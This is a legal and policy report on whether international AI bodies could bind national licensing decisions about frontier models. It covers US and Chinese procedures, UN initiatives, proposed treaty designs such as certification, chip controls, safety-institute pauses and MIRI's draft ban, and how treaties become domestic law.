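# Whether international bodies can bind national AI licensing decisions

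## National control of frontier AI and what a binding decision is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies train them, mostly in the United States and China, and so far only national governments and the European Union have had the legal power to keep one off the market. Scientists, heads of AI companies and a growing group of governments have proposed an international body to oversee these models. National authorities issue permits under national law, so a permit can remain valid at home even when the state owed other states a duty to refuse it. Lawyers know this problem from nuclear safety, aviation and trade, and the proposed body would face it too.

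In this report, a public authority makes a licensing decision when it grants, refuses, suspends, withdraws or sets conditions on permission to train, release or export an AI model. An international AI body is any existing or proposed organisation that several states set up to oversee frontier AI.

### What a licence does

Where a statute requires a licence, an activity is unlawful until the authority approves it, and the applicant must show that it meets the conditions. Operators of nuclear reactors and makers of new medicines work under such rules. For AI, lawmakers could require a licence for training runs above a certain amount of computing power, for public release, or for export. If developers needed a licence only for release, they could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without one, and a thief could steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

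Registration requires less of the developer, who tells the authority that a model exists and supplies some facts about it. The authority cannot reject a complete form, but if officials can withhold the registration number indefinitely, registration is in effect a licence. In an audit, an independent examiner checks the model or the company's procedures and reports the findings. A bad report has consequences only if another rule provides for them. Under a system of penalties, the developer releases the model at its own risk, and a regulator or court steps in after the developer has broken a rule or caused harm. Penalties do not delay harmless models, but they work badly where the harm exceeds what the company could pay, or where nobody can undo the release, as when a developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

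Licensing officials make mistakes, reviews take time, and large companies bear the expense more easily than small ones. But licensing has a practical advantage for an international body because it requires an identifiable authority to make a decision, which the body could try to prevent or reverse. Where a country relies on penalties alone, there is no official act for the body to challenge until something has gone wrong.

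### The United States: a voluntary process and an export order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the procedure. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which a developer may submit a model for evaluation against a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency administers the benchmark, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The developer and the government may choose the trusted partners together, and the order sets no criteria for choosing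 them.

All of this is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes a clause under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section. It does not remove powers that Congress had already granted elsewhere, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

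The Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard from another American company that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

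The prohibition did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, which then returned to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted until the Department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), after 18 days.

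The Department's claim to this authority is doubtful. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no earlier case in which it had treated an AI model itself, rather than the model's weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Department had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to control such access, which would be unnecessary if the Department already had that power. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. The directive's withdrawal did not settle whether the Department had the authority to issue it, and it could try the same approach again.

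Commentators have called the resulting arrangement licensing in practice, or something close to it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates". According to a second commentary on Mondaq, participation could prove "de facto mandatory", because a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The June directive gave every developer a concrete example of that risk. On the day of the second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names the government had. By late July, Fortune (2026) described two months in which the administration had restricted and selectively released frontier models "with few rules or transparency".

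The label fits the directive better than it fits the executive order. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence, and supplying a foreigner without one would have been unlawful. A developer that declines the order's voluntary review commits no offence. The United States still lacks the rest of a licensing system: published criteria, a deadline for the decision, and an ordinary route of appeal. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as supporting a power to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that this would also favour large, well-funded companies. Until Congress acts, an international body that wanted an American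 model stopped would have to persuade the executive to use a discretionary and legally contested power, which the executive can drop within weeks.

### China: the filing of public services

China has a standing procedure, run by its national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If such a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires the provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

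In practice the provider tests its model and submits a file on training data, safeguards and test results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there examine the file and may test the model themselves before sending the file to Beijing. A technical standard of February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a second set of questions that the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the time. A company that only builds an application on a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration. The regulator counted 302 generative services on file at the end of 2024.

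The Chinese term is *bei'an*, or filing, because under China's Administrative Licensing Law a ministry or agency cannot create a new licence by its own rules. A provider nonetheless waits for the regulator's acceptance before opening a large public service, so the filing works much like a licence. Research, internal use and services not open to the mainland public fall outside the Interim Measures, and the standard deals chiefly with political material, discrimination and infringement of rights in a model's answers. A company could therefore train a model with dangerous cyber capabilities and use it in-house without any filing under these rules. The procedure has no counterpart to an international decision about training, but for a decision about public release there is at least an authority used to refusing approval.

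No country that hosts a leading developer appears to have a statute that generally requires a licence to train or release frontier models. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a general-purpose model off the market but does not require approval before release. California and South Korea also regulate developers without requiring a permit. California's 2025 frontier AI statute requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes risk-management duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

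### The international position at the end of 2026

The UN General Assembly set up two processes for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and other participants compare approaches, and the Assembly scheduled its first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither has the power to tell a state what to do about a model. In September 2026 the Panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

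On 21 September, Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, Anews, 2026).

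An institution with only these functions could establish that a model had crossed a threshold and call governments to a meeting, but it could not refuse or suspend the model's release. The statement also has no legal force and leaves the thresholds and any testing regime to later negotiation, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

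Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent. By late November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Support for oversight is wide, but the absences of the United States and China matter most for licensing because their authorities can regulate the leading developers. France's absence at the launch was different in that President Emmanuel Macron had his own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

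Two days after the launch, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the briefings. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested systems for states to assess frontier models.

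The American representative rejected global governance of AI development and the shifting of responsibility onto international organisations, according to the Russian outlet CNews in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's representative argued for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused major powers of protecting their lead through monopoly. The two countries may be closer on licensing than they sounded, because China can support limits without agreeing that an outside body may overrule its Cyberspace Administration. Trump repeated the American position in November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

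Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. The two governments held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House then promised another meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

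Ten days before the planned meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. By these accounts, the dialogue is a way to exchange information, and neither government has offered the other any say over which models it permits.

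Also in November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The text favours wider access to the technology for developing countries and opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise it. CNews reported that the full Assembly would take it up in December. A resolution of this type is a recommendation, whatever the vote. The framework for managing AI risks that Guterres put to governments at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in late November is also a recommendation. Gill had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

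### Two senses of "binding"

Suppose governments adopt a treaty that lets an international AI body forbid the release of a model. Arcadia, a hypothetical country that has joined the treaty, licenses a model under its own AI statute, and the body then forbids the model's release.

The decision is binding in the sense that Arcadia has a duty under international law to comply. If Arcadia lets the release go ahead, it breaches the treaty and becomes responsible to the other parties, which may demand that it end the breach and repair the damage, and may in some circumstances retaliate. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main codification of treaty law, prevents Arcadia from using its AI statute as an excuse. Arcadia is also responsible if an independent regulator issued the licence, because international law attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state.

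The developer, however, holds a licence that a competent authority issued under a valid statute. Unless Arcadian law gives effect to the body's decisions, the regulator may have no legal ground for revoking the licence, and if it tries, the developer can challenge it in an Arcadian court and win. A decision is binding inside the state only when national regulators and courts are legally required to apply it. Otherwise, the licence stays valid until the government finds a power to revoke it or parliament changes the statute.

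The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, addressed the separation between national and international law in the 1989 *ELSI* case. The mayor of Palermo had requisitioned an American-owned company's factory, and a higher Italian authority later annulled his order as unlawful. A chamber of the Court held that the order's unlawfulness under Italian law did not by itself put Italy in breach of its treaty with the United States. More relevant to licensing, it added that an act may be lawful under national law and still breach a treaty.

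An international body's decision can also bind a regulator under domestic law when the state has no international duty to follow it. A parliament could instruct its regulator to refuse every model on a list that an international body publishes, even if no treaty obliges the country to follow the list. A recommendation can therefore determine a national licensing decision if a statute refers to it, even where a strong treaty would have no effect.

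### Who speaks for an international organisation

Whether a decision binds a state depends first on which part of the organisation made it. In a political organ, delegates vote as their governments instruct, and the organ's decisions bind only as far as the founding treaty provides. The UN General Assembly can for the most part only recommend, while member states have agreed in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. The Council could in principle order states to stop a model that it judged a threat to international peace. This is the strongest existing power to bind states, but the United States and China, the two countries where it would matter most, can each veto such an order, as can the other three permanent members.

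A secretariat is the organisation's staff, who collect data, draft standards, sometimes carry out inspections, and speak in public through their head, as Guterres did in Bridgetown. A secretariat's finding may embarrass or persuade governments, but it creates a duty only where a treaty gives it legal effect. A tribunal is made up of judges or arbitrators who decide a dispute by applying law, and its judgment binds the states that were parties to the case. An International Court of Justice judgment binds no other state under Article 59 of the court's Statute, so a judgment against one country over one model would not change any other country's licences.

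### Consent to jurisdiction

An international tribunal can judge a state only if that state has accepted that the tribunal may hear the case, however good the claim against it. Lawyers call this acceptance consent to jurisdiction. States can give it to the International Court of Justice in several ways. Two states may agree to submit an existing dispute, or they may have joined a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. A state may also declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction generally, towards other states that have done the same, and it can attach reservations that exclude whole subjects.

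Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with such a general declaration in force. The United States ended its own in the 1980s, after the Court found that it could hear Nicaragua's case about American support for armed rebels. The People's Republic of China has never made one. A case against either country over a frontier model would therefore need a special agreement or a clause in a treaty that the country had joined. Governments often refuse such clauses or opt out of them when they ratify.

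A state can bind itself to obey an international AI body without accepting the jurisdiction of any court. If it then ignored the body, it would break international law, but no court could issue a binding judgment against it. UN organs can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. These opinions are not binding, though governments and other courts give them weight. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have to win two concessions from the United States and China, one on the body's powers and another on who may judge a refusal to comply.

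## The powers proposed for an international AI body

Researchers have published several designs for an international AI body since 2023. They disagree most about how much of the licensing decision the body should take from national regulators. To see how widely the designs differ, suppose the regulator in Arcadia, the hypothetical treaty party of the previous section, licenses a company to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations in a training run), and the international body objects.

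The run is about one and a half times as large as GPT-4's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4's training run at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and companies have since trained much larger models. On 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the run would take at least five weeks. If a body needs several months to decide, any objection would therefore come after the model had been trained.

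### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the proposal that would take the least power from national regulators. It calls for states to set up an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, much as the international aviation and shipping agencies audit them. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, the organization's staff would check that a country had enacted the agreed safety standards and could enforce them, but would not rule on any particular company or model.

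National regulators would do the licensing. In the scheme Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country would require one licence for developing and deploying a model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, another for the company that trains it, and a third for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Companies would file details of the training data, method and hardware in advance. Licensed data centres would have to refuse unlicensed companies and projects.

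Arcadia's run is 30 times the sample threshold, so it needs a licence and has one. If the regulator followed the standards, the organisation has no grounds to object, even if its staff consider the model dangerous. It could object only to a fault in Arcadia's system, such as the regulator skipping a required evaluation. Even then, it could not order the regulator to do anything, and the licence would remain valid.

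It could, however, withdraw Arcadia's certificate. Participating states would have laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop exporting AI chips to them. Admitting goods only from countries that meet an agreed standard is called conditional market access. In a stronger version, a state must have these laws to be certified. Trager and colleagues favour this because governments usually leave it to others to punish a violator. With the laws already in force, the trade restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to make a political effort to avoid them.

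Losing the certificate would hurt Arcadian exporters whose products contain AI, including companies that had nothing to do with the model, and their foreign customers. A developer that sold mainly at home might lose less than these companies would. Many businesses would then press the government to win the certificate back, as the design intends, but this is a heavy penalty for one licence and the organisation would hesitate to impose it. A review of a country's whole regulatory system would also probably take longer than a five-week training run.

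In support of trade sanctions, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. But customs officers can inspect timber more easily than they can trace a model inside software. Trager and colleagues concede that export controls would have to develop further to cope with software, and that the stronger version of their proposal could collapse if a few large markets left. An embargo on the United States or China would hurt the states imposing it, so the threat is weakest against the countries that license the leading developers.

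The proposal leaves the voting rule open. Its options include votes weighted by economic size, permanent seats, consensus, and seats reserved for the countries most advanced in AI. Under consensus, Arcadia could block the withdrawal of its own certificate if it sat on the board. States could create the organisation without a treaty, because the sanctions would rest on national trade law. Without a treaty, Arcadia would have no international duty to revoke the licence and would only face trade sanctions for keeping it.

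### Monitoring projects and withholding chips

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models his International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would develop common safety standards, monitor compliance, and help more countries benefit from AI. It would look at individual companies and data centres, unlike an organisation that audits only governments, although Belfield regards this as a difference of degree. The agency could begin monitoring by comparing what companies had promised with what they had published. Later, it might use cryptographic methods to check remotely whether chips were running an undeclared training job, and eventually send inspectors.

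National regulators would still grant the licences. Belfield expects them to require a risk assessment before the largest training runs and perhaps, in time, advance approval. He sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, more than three times the size of Arcadia's run. Arcadia would therefore not have to notify anyone before training, and the agency would have no basis to object at that stage. The model would still be tested before release.

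Suppose instead that the agency's members lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and that Arcadia's regulator approved the run without the required assessment. The agency could find Arcadia non-compliant, but the licence would remain valid. Members of a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would penalise a non-compliant state by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to it.

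The refusal would not stop the run, because the company already has its chips. It would cut Arcadia off from the next generation of chips, and Belfield argues that countries cannot protect themselves by stockpiling because chips become outdated within months or years. The refusal would harm the developer and every other Arcadian company that needed new chips, and foreign chipmakers would lose sales. Arcadia could regain access by complying again.

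Belfield gives no voting rule for the agency, although its findings would have serious consequences. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than a universal one, because the two powers are rivals, the United States fears espionage and China objects to existing export controls. China would then have no duty to follow the agency's standards. Pressuring the United States would require Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment from their main security partner. The scheme would work best against countries that import many chips and have little bargaining power. Belfield mentions that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

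Critics of a nuclear-style agency object that software is intangible and so harder to control than uranium. Belfield replies that inspectors can watch the training process because it needs vast amounts of equipment and electricity. This is a good answer for unfinished training runs, but it does not help once someone has stolen or published the weights. He accepts that his proposals would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers do without huge data centres.

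### Safety institutes that can call for a pause

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of these institutes would oversee all civilian and military models above a computing threshold chosen by the institutes. Other proposals reviewed in the paper would begin regulation at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One of them, Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so Arcadia could not lawfully license its run.

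Under the network, Arcadia's company would undergo tests during training, at intervals the institutes approved. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. If they found the risk unacceptable, Arcadia would have to ensure that the company paused development. This power could stop the training run before the model was complete, unlike a chip embargo or the withdrawal of a certificate.

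The licence would still not lapse by itself. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give the network "authority to pause development", but their detailed provisions leave enforcement to the states, so Arcadia's regulator would have to suspend the licence. The developer would bear the first losses from idle chips and delay, unless Arcadian law entitled it to compensation. If Arcadia refused to act, it would breach the treaty. The listed provisions contain no penalty for this, though Scholefield and colleagues consider shared benefits and trade the most promising inducements for states to take part.

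The provisions are also unclear about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. They require the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would justify a pause whenever the developer failed to persuade them. But states must act only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, so the run could continue if the institutes were unsure. Inconclusive results would be common. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

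No voting rule settles disagreements between institutes. The most thorough tests require security-cleared staff and access to a model's weights, so a government may allow only its own institute to perform them, and the others would have to accept its results. If Arcadia's institute approved the run and four foreign institutes objected, it is unclear whose view would prevail, and the four would probably have seen less of the evidence. The voluntary American review that began in 2026 already uses a classified benchmark, which Washington is unlikely to share widely.

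### A ban and an agency to administer it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction and wants governments to prevent its development. It sets out the powers it considers necessary in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Under the draft, states would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. A new International Superintelligence Agency would administer the limits.

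A state would report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to the agency before they began, supply all the training code, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency could refuse a run if it did not get enough access, and could order a pause later if the model showed worrying capabilities. Thirty days without a reply would count as approval, but the agency could extend that period any number of times, subject to an appeal against excessive delay. This is in effect an international licence, at least for runs whose data the agency cannot inspect to its satisfaction, although MIRI's commentary describes it as reporting without approval.

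Arcadia's run is 30 times larger than the ban allows, so Arcadia would breach the treaty by permitting it, whether or not the agency objected. The run would be lawful only with an exemption, which the agency's Executive Council could grant by a two-thirds vote for uses such as medical technology or safety evaluations, if the Director-General considered them safe.

The licence might nevertheless remain valid in Arcadia unless its parliament had enacted the treaty's ban on large runs. States promise in Article IV to ban these runs and not to permit them, but the article does not declare national licences void. MIRI used stronger language in Article X of the draft, which makes contract terms that stop whistleblowers from reporting violations "void and unenforceable".

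The Council's 15 members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, each with one vote and no veto. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could change the training thresholds immediately, without a vote, for 30 days. Keeping a change in force after that would require a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The United States and China could both vote against a limit and still be subject to it. A temporary change could hold up Arcadia's five-week run for most of its planned length, even if the Council later rejected the change.

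The Council would also decide by majority whether a state had violated the treaty. After a complaint, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the draft's "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

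A state could take Protective Actions on its own judgement if it had credible evidence of a serious violation. These would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but the Council would review them only afterwards. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so Arcadia's licence could expose the country to attack before the Council had voted. MIRI bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one. Article 103 also makes obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. MIRI says that it is not well versed in international law and offers the text as an illustration.

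The developer would lose the run and perhaps its chips. MIRI suggests that the United States might take control of private chips through eminent domain, the power to acquire private property for public use in return for compensation. Taxpayers could therefore bear part of the cost. Arcadia could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still take Protective Actions against it afterwards.

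In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its central aim is still to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, but it gives more weight to misuse and geopolitical instability alongside extinction. It relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, whereas the earlier draft sets up an agency open to all states. MIRI had already mentioned a two-country agreement as an alternative in its commentary on that draft, because each side would give up less autonomy. Such an arrangement is easier to imagine than a council in which six votes could bind both powers, but other countries would have less influence over the limits.

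### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international licensing body for atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect all the others. National regulators would therefore have had no dangerous plants to license. Anyone who ran a dangerous project without the authority's licence, or contrary to its terms, would face punishment.

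Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment, but he did not seek to change the veto on other subjects. The Soviet Union rejected the arrangement and proposed that states first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Under Baruch's timetable, the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working, while Soviet territory was open to inspection. The Soviet government also expected to be in a minority in any international body at the time.

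On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet agreement and never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

If AI had a body of this kind, Arcadia's licence would not be enough for the company to go ahead with the training run. The licence might remain valid under national law, but the company would also need one from the international authority, or the authority would carry out the training itself. If the run went ahead anyway, Arcadia would lose the project and face punishment that no ally on the Security Council could block.

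The Soviet refusal does not prove that great powers will always reject majority decisions. In 1946 the United States had the weapon and could count on most of the votes, and of the two powers only the Soviet Union resisted Baruch's plan. Today the United States and China both have advanced AI industries, and neither could be confident of a majority in a 15-member council, so both have a reason to insist on a veto.

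### Cross-border harm and competition between regulators

The argument for an international body starts from the harm Arcadia's model can do to people in other countries. Trager and colleagues point out that foreigners can use a model online, thieves can copy it, and someone can release a pathogen far from where AI helped design it. Arcadia would collect most of the jobs and tax revenue from the training run while other countries bore part of the risk. Those countries therefore have good reason to want a say before it starts.

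Regulators also compete for developers. If Arcadia required six months of tests and its neighbour required none, a developer could train its model there instead, and each government would be under pressure to relax its rules. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that would attract AI companies with lax rules as tax havens attract money. This is an argument for common minimum standards, which certification could provide without an international vote on each training run. Developers would also benefit, because they could avoid repeating similar tests for a dozen governments.

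Small countries may want help with the technical work of monitoring AI companies. Trager and colleagues would let them ask the international organisation to do it on their behalf, while they kept the power to punish. Outside inspection is also more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared it to a lift inspection, which people would trust less if the building's owner did it.

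There is less agreement on whether central authority would be faster. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* gives the Director-General emergency powers, partly because technical experts may not trust governments to settle technical questions and adapt quickly. Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to respond sooner than an agency that must refer violations to the Security Council. An international official could probably change a number in a treaty faster than governments could renegotiate it. But a national authority is better placed to stop a company. In June 2026, for example, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models.

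### Secrecy, capture and democratic control

Inspectors who know enough to judge a training run may also learn how to copy it. Trager and colleagues worry that an international body's staff could pick up algorithms, data techniques and training settings, or that hackers could steal them from its files, so they leave inspection of the leading companies to the companies' home states. MIRI's draft would expose much more, because the agency would receive the complete training code for the runs it supervised. The draft includes safeguards such as access logs and rules against copying, but rival states would still have to trust each other's nationals on the agency's staff.

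Even a published threshold can reveal sensitive information. If a company discovered how to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the threshold should fall by a similar factor, but an unexplained cut would alert rivals that someone had made a breakthrough. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, as states sometimes share intelligence findings without revealing their sources. They admit that such a recommendation would persuade fewer governments.

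Companies or powerful states could capture the body, meaning that they gain control of the organisation supervising them. A few companies have much of the expertise in frontier AI, and the body would have to hire or consult their people. Trager and colleagues describe the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certification body, as a model for limiting industry influence. Its environmental, social and economic members have equal voting power. This would not solve the problem of powerful states, which may refuse to join unless they receive extra influence. MIRI acknowledges that governments might doubt an agency's independence from its most powerful members. One alternative in its commentary is to centralise only the limits on AI and let states arrange verification and enforcement themselves.

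Democratic control is harder to preserve as the body's powers grow. Arcadian voters can elect a parliament that changes the licensing statute, but they cannot remove a Director-General who changes a threshold overnight. Under MIRI's draft, their government also could not amend the treaty's main text if any other party objected. With certification, parliament keeps the final decision as long as the country is willing to accept the loss of trade.

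National control also has a democratic weakness, because people outside Arcadia have no vote on a model that could harm them. All 193 UN member states had a place at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first AI forum that broad. But a small council or a few leading states would probably have the main say in a body with real powers, so most of the people affected would have only indirect influence over it.

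A narrow mandate could make the transfer of power easier to accept. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, considers an international threshold achievable if governments review it as algorithms improve and confine it to four extreme risks. Arcadia's parliament would then know more precisely what it was giving up, but it would still have to accept someone else's judgement on whether a particular training run posed one of those risks.

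## How an international decision becomes law for a national regulator

Arcadia's regulator can carry out an international body's decision only if national law gives it the power to do so. That depends largely on what the government and parliament did when Arcadia joined the treaty.

### From signature to judicial review

A government usually signs a treaty before ratifying it. Signing does not normally oblige the state to carry the treaty out, though the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. Ratification is the formal act of joining, and many countries require the legislature to approve it. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent, and they can attach conditions. When the U.S. Senate (1997) consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections, it made its conditions "binding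 upon the President".

The legislature may then have to pass an implementing statute, which gives a regulator its powers and sets penalties for companies. This can take more than a year. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the statute until October 1998. Before it passed, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the country was not in full compliance and that chemical companies had no guidelines for the reports they had to file.

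The statute's wording determines what the regulator must do. If Arcadia's statute requires the regulator to refuse a licence whenever the international body objects, the regulator has no choice. If the regulator must only "have regard to" the objection, it can consider the body's reasons and license the run anyway.

Finally, a court can review whether the regulator acted within the law. A developer that loses its licence can nearly always sue. People who think the regulator should have refused a licence may find it harder, because many courts require them to show that the decision harms them personally.

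### Countries that apply treaties directly and countries that need a statute

The Netherlands applies many treaties directly. Under Articles 93 and 94 of its constitution, treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions bind everyone once the government has published them, if their content allows it, and they override conflicting Dutch statutes. An international decision that "no company may train a model above this threshold" could therefore bind a Dutch developer without further legislation. A decision that "states shall ensure" the same result probably could not, because it would require governments to act and let them choose how.

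British courts do not enforce a treaty until an Act of Parliament gives it effect, because ministers make treaties and could otherwise change the law without Parliament. Since 2010 ministers have had to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. But completing this stage does not make a treaty part of domestic law. Judges may use the treaty to interpret an ambiguous statute, but they cannot give a regulator a power that Parliament withheld. Britain could therefore ratify an AI treaty and still have no legal means of stopping a training run that the treaty forbids.

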